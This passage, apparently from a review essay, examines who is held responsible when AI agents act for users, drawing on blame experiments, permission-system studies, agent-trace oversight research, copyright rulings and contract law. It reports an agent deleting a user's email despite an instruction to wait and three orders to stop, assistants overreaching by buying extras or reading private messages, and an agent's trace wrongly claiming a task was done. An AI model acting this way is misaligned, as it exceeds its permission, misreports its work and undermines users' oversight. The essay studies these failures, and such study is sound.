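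The role swap result even agrees with the loan experiments, since participants blamed an AI less than a human for deciding to hack the bank. Both teams attribute their results to autonomy. Participants were told that the AI in the bank story made the harmful decision alone, but in the loan stories they had to guess who had made it, and they apparently assumed that the human had more freedom to do so.

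Another difference is that the people in the loan stories had a job that included checking applications, while Henry was an ordinary customer. As the surveys of developers suggested, people may hold someone answerable because of her role, even if they think a machine made the mistake. The single slider also forced participants to choose between the team members, unlike the separate scales.

One experiment could settle much of this by keeping the loan error the same and varying both the teammate and what the audit reveals. If perceived autonomy is the explanation, people should hold a person with an AI teammate more responsible than one with a human teammate when the audit leaves the cause open, and less responsible when it shows that the AI acted alone. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether their effect reverses when the AI has broad authority.

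The traveller's colleague could therefore blame either her or the agent, depending on when he asks. At 7:00 he knows only that the cab has gone, and he may well assume that she moved it. If she shows him her request and a log showing that the agent chose 6:15, he may blame the agent more, although nobody's conduct has changed. If the log also shows that the agent warned her about him the night before, he would probably go back to blaming her. The view that design decides predicts this, but neither set of experiments tested a warning that the user ignored.

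### The moral crumple zone

Early assumptions about an accident can hurt whoever was at the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Misled by other readings, the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported "human error". The control room's poor design got less attention, as did managers who had put up with recurring blockages in the pipes.

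Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control back to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated systems. They raised the nose when they needed to lower it. Coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts.

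In 2018, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that automatic braking was switched off.

In all three cases, the operators did make mistakes or look away, but Elish objects to treating their part as the whole explanation. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software fault. The press blamed the computer, not the technicians, who could not have seen the fault. Investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. Elish infers that crumple zones are most likely just after a well-publicised accident that the operator seems to have been able to prevent.

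A few famous accidents can't show how often this happens. They also involve trained operators on duty, while someone who gives an agent a goal chose to start the task and may have been able to set limits. Heavy blame makes her a crumple zone only if it exceeds the control she had. By that standard, the company that told Henry to supervise its AI was trying to make him a crumple zone. Carro and Lagnado's participants, who knew about the missing tests, mostly didn't go along with this.

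### Where the AI's share goes

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for something like a crumple zone in a preregistered experiment with 199 Americans who acted as jurors. Each read two stories of accidental harm, such as an AI deleting a business's data without checking. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI could not bear legal fault and divided the fault again among the other three.

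Of the 190 people whose answers passed the checks, 36% put some blame on the AI in at least one story. Some said it had acted with some independence. Others blamed it a little but thought the company should have taught it better.

Three participants who read about a leaked manuscript began with the same division and ended with very different ones:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
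| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Scaled everyone up in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Shifted fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user received some of the AI's share of the blame. That figure includes people who increased everyone else's share proportionally, which isn't obviously unfair. In 27% of the answers, the victim or the user received more blame than proportional scaling would have given them.

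This is some evidence that people shift an AI's blame onto someone nearby when they can't leave it with the AI. But all the participants learned that the AI couldn't bear fault, so there was no comparison group to show how much answers change just because people answer twice. The person nearby was also sometimes the victim, whom participants might blame for other reasons. They might decide, for example, that the traveller's colleague should have checked the pickup time himself.

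### Less credit and no less blame

The experiments so far concern failures, but users also want recognition when things go well. In 2023, Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and others proposed that generative AI creates a *credit–blame asymmetry*, in which people earn less credit for good results but can still be blamed for bad ones. People usually earn credit through effort or skill, and AI reduces the need for both. But carelessness is enough for someone to be blamed, and a person can be just as careless with an AI as without one.

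Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,802 people in four countries (*Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, 2024). Participants read about Robin, who either writes a blog post by hand or produces it by giving a chatbot short prompts, then skims it and publishes it. The post turns out to contain either useful advice or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

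| Country | Change in credit when Robin used a standard chatbot | Change in blame when Robin used a standard chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | +11.4 |
| United States | −24.7 | +5.5 (not significant) |
| China | −11.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |

In Singapore, a programming error spoiled the comparison with handwritten posts. In the other three countries, Robin got less credit for a post written with the chatbot than for a handwritten one, but not significantly less blame. When the chatbot had been trained on Robin's earlier writing, Robin got about as much credit as for a handwritten post, perhaps because people counted the effort Robin had put into that writing.

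This result is compatible with the bank story, where leaving the means to an AI seemed to save Henry a lot of blame. Robin had the finished post on the screen and chose to publish it after a quick look, while Henry's AI robbed the bank before he saw any plan. One participant wrote of Robin, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." This supports the view that users remain responsible for what they approve. It is weaker evidence about their responsibility for what they ask for, because the experiment never varied how much detail Robin put in the prompts.

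### Judging oneself

Most of these ratings come from observers with nothing at stake. A user who has caused harm has reasons to see it differently, and in the fourth study by Nyilasy and colleagues, people assigned themselves less responsibility than they assigned Jo in the same position. With an AI teammate, the average ratings were 55.6 for themselves and 64.1 for Jo. The AI raised both ratings by about the same amount, so people held themselves more responsible than they did without it, but still less responsible than Jo.

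Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, found a more self-serving pattern. In three preregistered studies with 1,259 people, participants attributed moral responsibility to an AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. This suggests the traveller would more readily say "the agent did it" about her own agent than about somebody else's. The loan experiment only partly fits this pattern. Participants left more responsibility to the AI when they judged themselves (about 44 points) than when they judged Jo (about 36), but they shifted about as much onto a human colleague. People may therefore excuse themselves by blaming any partner, not just an AI.

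People who imagine working at a bank also risk nothing by accepting half the responsibility for its errors, whereas the traveller might have to pay for her colleague's new ticket. A more realistic experiment would let people instruct an agent that then costs another participant money, and ask the user, the victim and an observer to divide the blame. Half of the participants would see a record of which choices were the agent's. If users and victims still disagreed after reading the same record, their disagreement would have more to do with self-interest than with uncertainty about who chose what.

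## Whether users exercise the control they believe they have

The developer in Carro and Lagnado's bank story expected Henry to supervise his AI and step in when necessary. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was watching her agent when it started deleting her email. It kept deleting after she told it to stop.

### The deleted inbox

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. She had asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. Her screenshots, which Willison (2026) reproduced, show that at 6:00 pm she asked what was going on, and by 6:03 she had ordered it to stop three times. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.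 She killed the processes by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*.

The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Compaction shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. That reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction.

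An engineer asked Yue whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake. She answered, "Rookie mistake tbh," and said the test inbox had made her overconfident (Landymore, *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*). She added that alignment researchers "aren't immune to misalignment", so she apparently thought the agent had also misbehaved.

Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, asked whether the user, the developer or a lack of regulation was responsible in such cases. The phrase in the title comes from Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, who discussed the incident at a technology conference. She used it for companies that excuse themselves by blaming the algorithm. Yue had instead blamed herself, and she did make a mistake, but that doesn't excuse a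 product that keeps deleting emails after being told three times to stop.

Yue felt in control because she had told the agent to wait. But her instruction was only text in a conversation, and nothing outside the model enforced it. If separate software had blocked every deletion until she approved it, losing the instruction would have mattered much less. Many agents have such permission systems, but they protect users only if users make good decisions with them.

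### Eighteen actions to supervise

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three permission systems. The 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing a trip plan. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach:

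- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old timesheet
- reading bank transactions
- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was travelling

Nobody told participants which actions were which.

One group approved or denied every action. In another, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting eight run automatically and sending the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant for a decision. Before the day began, people in the last group wrote their own rules for four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information). For each kind, they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or could never do it. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

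| | Approved every action | Automated review | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of approval requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action and 14.5 points less than people with automated review, though only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all necessary actions, so the other two groups didn't block more overreach by refusing actions indiscriminately.

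Participants decided on most overreach actions individually rather than through a standing rule. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions the group faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. "Ask" rules sent the remaining 199 to the participants, who approved 133. Participants had therefore explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

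The choice of "ask" is understandable. A user who forbids all spending can't get a ride to the airport, but one who allows it may end up with a lounge pass. Private information posed no such conflict, because the assistant never needed any for the task. A "never" rule would have blocked both of the assistant's attempts to read it without hindering the task, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They didn't know what would come up, so they postponed the decision.

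It is less clear why they then approved so much. People who had banned a kind of action never got a request for it, so their approval rate rose partly because they saw fewer of the requests they were most likely to refuse. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group also let through more overreach in total, even when the actions its rules blocked are counted as refusals. The number of requests doesn't explain it either, since people who were asked to approve every action received the most requests and blocked the most overreach. Perhaps writing rules made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment can't test this because Yan compared complete designs that differed in several ways.

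### Whether approving overreach is a loss of control

Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, even if the participant liked it. A participant who approved the lounge pass may simply have wanted one. Even among people who approved every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport, which most users would probably find harmless.

However, some participants approved things they had said they didn't want. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked them about similar actions, such as buying an optional add-on or reading private messages. The assistant later asked the rule-writers to approve 56 overreach actions that matched something they had said it should never do, and they approved 24. They may have had good reasons to change their minds once they saw the details, but they may also have found it easier to refuse a hypothetical request than one from an assistant in the middle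 of a job.

Participants in all three groups reported high control, and Yan found no reliable difference between the groups. Yet those who wrote their own rules stopped less of what the assistant did beyond its task than the others did.

The participants risked no real money or messages, and they took an average of about eleven minutes to finish. Yan randomly assigned only the first recruits to the three groups, then recruited more people for the rule-writing group because it was smaller. Among the 94 people randomly assigned, the rule-writers did even worse, blocking 25 points less overreach than people who approved every action and 19 points less than people with automated review. The later recruits therefore didn't create the difference, though only 16 of the 94 wrote rules.

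The traveller who tells her agent to ask before changing any booking has written an "ask" rule. If software enforces the rule, she controls whether the agent changes the cab booking, but the rule protects her colleague only if she thinks of him when the agent asks.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Yan's participants supervised an assistant once, but people who use an agent for months might learn when to step in, or they might stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data on this from Claude Code, which by default requires the user to approve each action.

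Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.

Anthropic interprets this as users shifting their attention from routine requests to the moments when it matters. In its account, new users check every action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Fewer interventions can accompany better work. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

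The same figures could also mean that users tire of approval requests, turn them off and then notice less of what the agent does. Interruptions could still rise, because users who no longer approve each action can't stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

Some interruptions probably caught a mistake early, but many had little to do with preventing harm. In 32% of cases, users interrupted to give missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that they already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements.

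Each reading may be true of different people. The figures are averages for users with a given amount of experience, so they don't show whether the people who approve everything automatically are also the ones who interrupt. The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five sessions a day.

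To choose between the readings, we would need to know how often the agent did something its user would have objected to, and how often the user stopped it. A rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% is an improvement only if people interrupt at the right moments. Watching is feasible in most turns, since the typical one lasts about 45 seconds, but it is much harder in the longest ones. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026.

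People also seem less involved in more complex work. In a separate sample of agents that other companies built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as involving a person when they didn't. On complex tasks in Claude Code, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Users' control therefore depends partly on whether the model asks when it should.

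Anthropic has since introduced an option between approving every action by hand and skipping approval entirely. Before each action runs, a classifier checks it for potential damage, such as mass deletion of files, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Willison thinks this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, which he says is "clearly not going to result in safe behavior". But he notes that, on the figures he was discussing, auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

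### How developers supervise agents

Approving and interrupting are only two ways to supervise an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work and found four kinds of oversight:

- **Limits set beforehand.** The developer configures what the agent may do before giving it a task.
- **Joint planning.** The developer and the agent work out the approach together.
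- **Live monitoring.** The developer watches the agent work and can redirect or stop it.
- **Later review.** The developer checks the result after the agent has finished.

The traveller could forbid changes to shared bookings, agree an itinerary with the agent, watch it search and read the confirmation. Reading the confirmation would help her least, because the agent will already have moved the cab booking by then.

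Even developers struggled to review code after agents had written it, so some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves a lot of reading but is risky when the agent also wrote the tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. That is sensible if developers check the parts where a mistake would do the most damage, but they have to know which parts those are.

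Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and all 17 were fairly experienced with agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to find oversight harder.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how people decide on permission requests. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

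| What survey respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They fully understand the agent's behaviour | 73.0% |
| They have doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed | 62.6% |
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim permission requests | 33.6% |
| They approve requests by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

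More than a third of survey respondents must have said both that they fully understand the agent and that they have doubted its account of what it was doing. Both answers can be true, since someone may know how a tool works in general without knowing what it is doing at a given moment. But the interviewees were less confident, and nearly half described their understanding as partial or absent. One said he understood only what he could observe, such as the output.

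Several interviewees found the requests tiring. One described reading and approving them as "exhausting", and another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for requests in Claude Code. A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most requests may be reasonable. A third of respondents admitted becoming less careful, which is better evidence. The true share could well be higher, since people may not notice the change or want to admit it.

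Practitioners seem to save their attention for the requests that worry them. Almost all were more willing to let an agent read files than make changes, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrative access. This strategy works when a request is obviously dangerous, as when an agent asked one interviewee for permission to delete his C drive. It works less well when the request looks harmless. The same interviewee had also approved an action, and the agent did something other than what he expected.

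### Mistakes in the record of the work

Many agents show a trace, a record of their steps and reasons. A user who let the agent work alone can read the trace afterwards to find out what happened. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent uses a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions, so they have several ways to correct it.

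In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had also assumed the family didn't live in Washington state, which affected the price.

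The trace was long and repetitive, and some participants chose not to pursue their doubts. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." In another task, a participant asked for a pizza and two side dishes. The participant believed the trace, which listed all three as added to the basket. The basket contained only two.

Some of what looks like poor oversight was a reasonable choice. One participant noticed that the agent had found five of six recipes and used her control to decide that five was enough. Participants who didn't know that the youth price was a guess couldn't decide whether to accept it.

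The researchers then tested shorter summaries in a second study with 12 people. Participants rejected only 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. A sensible series of steps can reassure users even when the agent has done one of them badly.

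For the final study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the trace, with links to the evidence for each. They prepared the list by hand and copied any errors in the agent's account, so a requirement could have a green tick when the agent had only claimed to meet it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers were wrong.

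| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The small improvement in accuracy came entirely from participants judging correct answers more accurately. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They found mistakes faster with the new display, but when they missed a mistake, they were also more confident in their judgement. That increase in confidence is based on only 11 judgements for each display, so its size is uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual practice of listing and summarising an agent's steps creates an "illusion of accountability".

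Participants could search the web and had about five minutes for each answer. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so users might catch fewer mistakes outside the study. As in the earlier experiment on editing an agent's plan, being able to correct the system helped little when people couldn't spot its mistakes.

### Delegation regret

Users sometimes know exactly what the agent did and still wish they could have stopped it. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) calls this *delegation regret*, meaning dissatisfaction with an agent that made no error but went beyond what the user would have authorised.

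Researchers asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five tasks with OpenClaw in a test environment. In one task, the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor. The others involved finding a deadline in a folder, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking which version of an assignment to submit.

Students trusted the agent least with the email. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust was 3.10 for this task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the others. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and 2.85 or less for the other tasks, and all 20 students raised the lack of a confirmation step. Choosing the wrong assignment could have harmed them more than an awkward email, but they could check the file before submitting it, whereas the email had already reached another person. Pochampally and colleagues therefore suggest that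 people most want to be asked about actions that are irreversible and visible to others. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

The task was to draft *and send* the email, so the agent didn't overreach in the ordinary sense by sending it. One student acknowledged that he had told the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the draft. He might have wanted to add or remove something. If other users think the same way, a request for an outcome isn't always final permission for the action that achieves it, because the user may expect another chance to decide.

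Quality may also partly explain the students' regret. They rated the agent's success at 3.70 for the email and at least 4.30 for every other task. But eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them, although the schedule was useful.

Fifteen of the 20 students wanted better previews before the agent acted. The study didn't provide previews, so it can't show how the students would have used them. The people who wrote rules in Yan's study wanted something similar and often chose "ask", but they then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. People clearly value the chance to refuse, but it may reduce their regret more than it changes the outcome.

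### How far felt control and actual control diverge

Yue's case shows the widest gap between believed and actual control. She believed that the agent would keep following her instruction and that it would stop if she told it to, and she was wrong about both. She could only stop it by getting to the computer and killing the processes, and by the time she did, the damage had begun.

Yan's participants, by contrast, could refuse whenever the assistant asked, and those who wrote rules could have banned whole categories of action. Their sense of control was therefore mostly accurate. Their oversight fell short, at least by the standard of keeping the assistant to its task. But someone who approves an action she could have stopped has still decided to let it happen, so their control was not an illusion.

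The people reading traces fell somewhere in between. They could reject any answer, but this was of little use when they couldn't recognise a mistake. They missed nearly half the wrong answers, often because they didn't know that the agent had guessed or skipped something.

In these cases, people's sense of control was a poor guide to how much they caught. Yan's groups differed by 20 percentage points in blocking but showed no reliable difference in reported control. With about 35 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in feeling, but it found no sign that people who blocked less felt less in control. In the trace study, participants became more confident about wrong answers without catching any more of them. Rules, approval buttons and green ticks may reassure users because they are visible, while mistakes that users don't notice give them no reason to feel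 less in control.

These results partly support the view that a permission system's design determines how well users oversee an AI. People supervising the same assistant on the same task blocked quite different amounts of overreach depending on the design. But the design that let people set the most rules for themselves protected them least, so giving users more say doesn't necessarily lead to better oversight.

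The evidence is weaker for the prediction that people check less when they state only a goal, because none of these studies compared them with people who chose the steps themselves. A traveller who makes every booking herself can also forget her colleague, and these studies didn't measure how much more often she would forget him after handing the job to an agent.

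## Where law and contracts place responsibility

Law and contracts have their own tests of who owns a result and who must answer for it. If the colleague who missed his flight wants somebody to pay for a new ticket, knowing whether the traveller felt in control of the booking won't help him much. In the United States, a user who states only the result she wants probably has too little control to be the author of what the system makes, but the contract she accepted may still make her responsible for it.

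### Prompts and authorship

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) that prompts alone did not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors, at least with the technology then generally available. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself, and the Office regards a prompt as essentially an instruction that conveys ideas. It relied partly on joint authorship cases in which someone who gave detailed directions but had no influence over how another person carried them out did not become an author of the result.

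To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, and added a long list of instructions about lighting and style. Gemini produced the cat and the pipe but left out the "highly detailed wood". It filled in the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different picture.

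Revising a prompt hundreds of times doesn't make a user the author of the picture, in the Copyright Office's view, because copyright doesn't reward effort and each new prompt produces another unpredictable result. A user who stops when she gets one she likes has accepted the system's interpretation of her idea. Daniel Gervais, a professor who commented on the question, compared this to going to a gallery to look for a painting of an elephant at sunset, where finding the right one doesn't make the visitor its author.

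Other professors told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should count as authorship if the output reflects the user's original conception. The Office does not think unpredictable output alone rules out authorship. It accepts that Jackson Pollock was the author of his paintings, although he couldn't control exactly where the paint landed, because he chose the colours and layers and made the movements himself. On this reasoning, a user who could dictate enough of what appears in a picture might qualify as its author, and the Office said that better technology could change its conclusion.

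It also warned that technology could reduce users' control, for instance by rewriting their prompts automatically. PaCC rewrites prompts too, so a tool may make people feel more agency without improving their claim to authorship.

Users can still have copyright in what they add:

- **Their own work as input.** An artist gave an AI system a hand-drawn illustration, and its outlines remained visible in the output. The Office registered the human drawing but not the realistic lighting and shading that the AI added.
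- **Selection and arrangement.** The author of a comic book with AI-generated pictures had copyright in how she combined the pictures with text, but not in the individual pictures.
- **Changes to the output.** Editing an AI's work can earn protection for the edits. So can tools that let users select and regenerate parts of an image, if they give enough creative control.

In all of these cases, the user has gone beyond stating a goal and done some of the creative work.

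By the summer of 2026, American courts had not settled how much prompting counts toward authorship. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on 2 March 2026, but Stephen Thaler had named his AI as the sole author and conceded that no human contributed creatively (AI Law Wiki, *Supreme Court Denies Review Thaler v Perlmutter*, 2026). *Allen v. Perlmutter* is a better test because Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to refine an image, which the Copyright Office refused to register (Mayer Brown, 2026). Allen argues that photographers get copyright even when chance affects their pictures, while the government answers that he gave ideas to a system that made its own expressive choices (Frankfurt Kurnit, *Copyrighting AI and Art*). He was still asking the court to overturn the refusal in July 2026 (Romano Law, *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test*, 2026).

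Other countries may give more weight to setting the goal. The U.S. Copyright Office described a 2023 case in which the Beijing Internet Court recognised a user as the author of an image after he chose over 150 prompts and made further adjustments. The Office, by contrast, compares much the same activity to rolling dice. The Beijing ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts.

### What users agree to

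Under contracts, rights and responsibility depend less on who made the creative choices. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood on 12 February 2026. The companies generally gave users any rights the companies had in the output, and made users responsible for checking it and using it lawfully. They differed in how much of the financial risk they passed on to users.

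| Provider | What the terms place on the user |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | She must evaluate output for accuracy and suitability, with human review where appropriate. Some business customers get protection against claims over output, but lose it if they disable or ignore relevant safety features |
| Anthropic | She uses the service, including actions it takes, at her own risk. Anthropic's total liability is at most $100 or what she paid, whichever is greater |
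| GitHub Copilot | She must ensure that suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights |
| Replit | She must cover any loss Replit suffers because of her use of the platform |
| Cursor | She must defend the company against claims arising from unauthorised use, legal violations or content she submits |
| JetBrains | She must cover claims relating to her inputs and outputs |

Treude points out that these terms treat delegation as a kind of use, so the user is responsible for the output regardless of how much the agent decided. This resembles the view that users remain responsible, but the terms apply whether or not a particular user can inspect the work or refuse to release it. The products also rarely remind users of these duties, which a user may have seen only when opening an account.

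The promise of ownership may also give users fewer rights than it suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic assign users the companies' rights in the output, "if any". If the Copyright Office is right, a program written entirely from a prompt may have no copyright to assign. The user could then be unable to stop a competitor from copying the program, but still have to deal with a customer whose data the program deleted.

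### Whether the rules contradict each other

Authorship and liability have different purposes, so a person can have too little control to be the author of a work and still be liable for the harm it causes, even if that seems unfair. Copyright lets one person stop others from copying a work, so it makes sense to ask whether that person created the expression. Liability rules determine who bears a loss. That may be the person who made the harmful thing, but it may instead be someone who took the risk, stood to gain from it or could have prevented the harm.

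People can already be liable for things they didn't create. A newspaper, for example, can be liable for a reader's libellous letter because it chose to publish it. Similarly, a user's acceptance of an AI's output is poor evidence that she created it, but a good reason to hold her responsible for releasing it if she had a fair chance to check it first. The participants who blamed Robin for publishing a chatbot's disinformation seem to have reasoned this way.

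This defence is weaker when an agent acts before anyone accepts the result, as with the 6:15 cab. It also doesn't justify every term in these contracts, since a company may be able to prevent a fault far more easily than a user who can't recognise it. A $100 cap reflects how much the company was willing to risk and is very weak evidence of how much control the user had.

The terms also bind only the people who agreed to them. The traveller's colleague never accepted her agent's terms of service, so they don't by themselves stop him from making a claim against the company. But if he succeeded, the company might try to recover its loss from her under terms like Replit's.

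### Bookings that nobody reviewed

The cab company only needs to know whether the traveller has to honour the booking. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, covers contracts made by "electronic agents", meaning programs that can act without a person's attention. Every American state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, as set out in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person, or with another electronic agent even if no individual knew of or reviewed what the two programs did.

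The traveller therefore can't get out of the booking just because she never saw it. In their commentary, the drafters wrote that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. They considered an electronic agent a tool, and thought that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results.

The drafters' examples are closer to a fixed rule than to a bare goal. In one, a company's computer orders more goods when stock reaches a programmed level. Because somebody chose that level, the order fairly clearly expresses the company's intention. A request such as "make sure I catch my flight" less clearly expresses an intention to move a shared cab to 6:15. The drafters foresaw that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

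The Act also gives people more protection from their own mistakes than from their agents' mistakes. Suppose the traveller books 6:15 by mistake on the cab company's automated website, and the site gives her no chance to correct it. Under section 10, she can get out of the booking if she promptly reports the mistake, returns anything she received and hasn't benefited from it. If her own agent chooses the wrong time, that rule doesn't apply, and she has to rely on her contract or the ordinary law of mistake. The drafters wanted to encourage businesses to add confirmation screens, but in 1999 they were thinking mainly of customers who typed their own orders.

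Section 14 determines only whether a contract can exist, not whether the traveller owes her colleague anything or whether she can recover the cost of a bad booking from the company that made her agent.

### When a business deploys the system

A business usually can't avoid responsibility for its software by treating it as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered a claim by Jake Moffatt, who had booked flights after his grandmother's death. According to the airline's chatbot, customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, and Air Canada refused the refund.

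Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

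The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. AI coding companies, by contrast, make users responsible for checking the AI's output. Part of the difference is that Moffatt was relying on a business's description of its own policy, while a developer has asked for new work that she will use herself. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract but didn't provide the relevant part, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a written term would have protected it.

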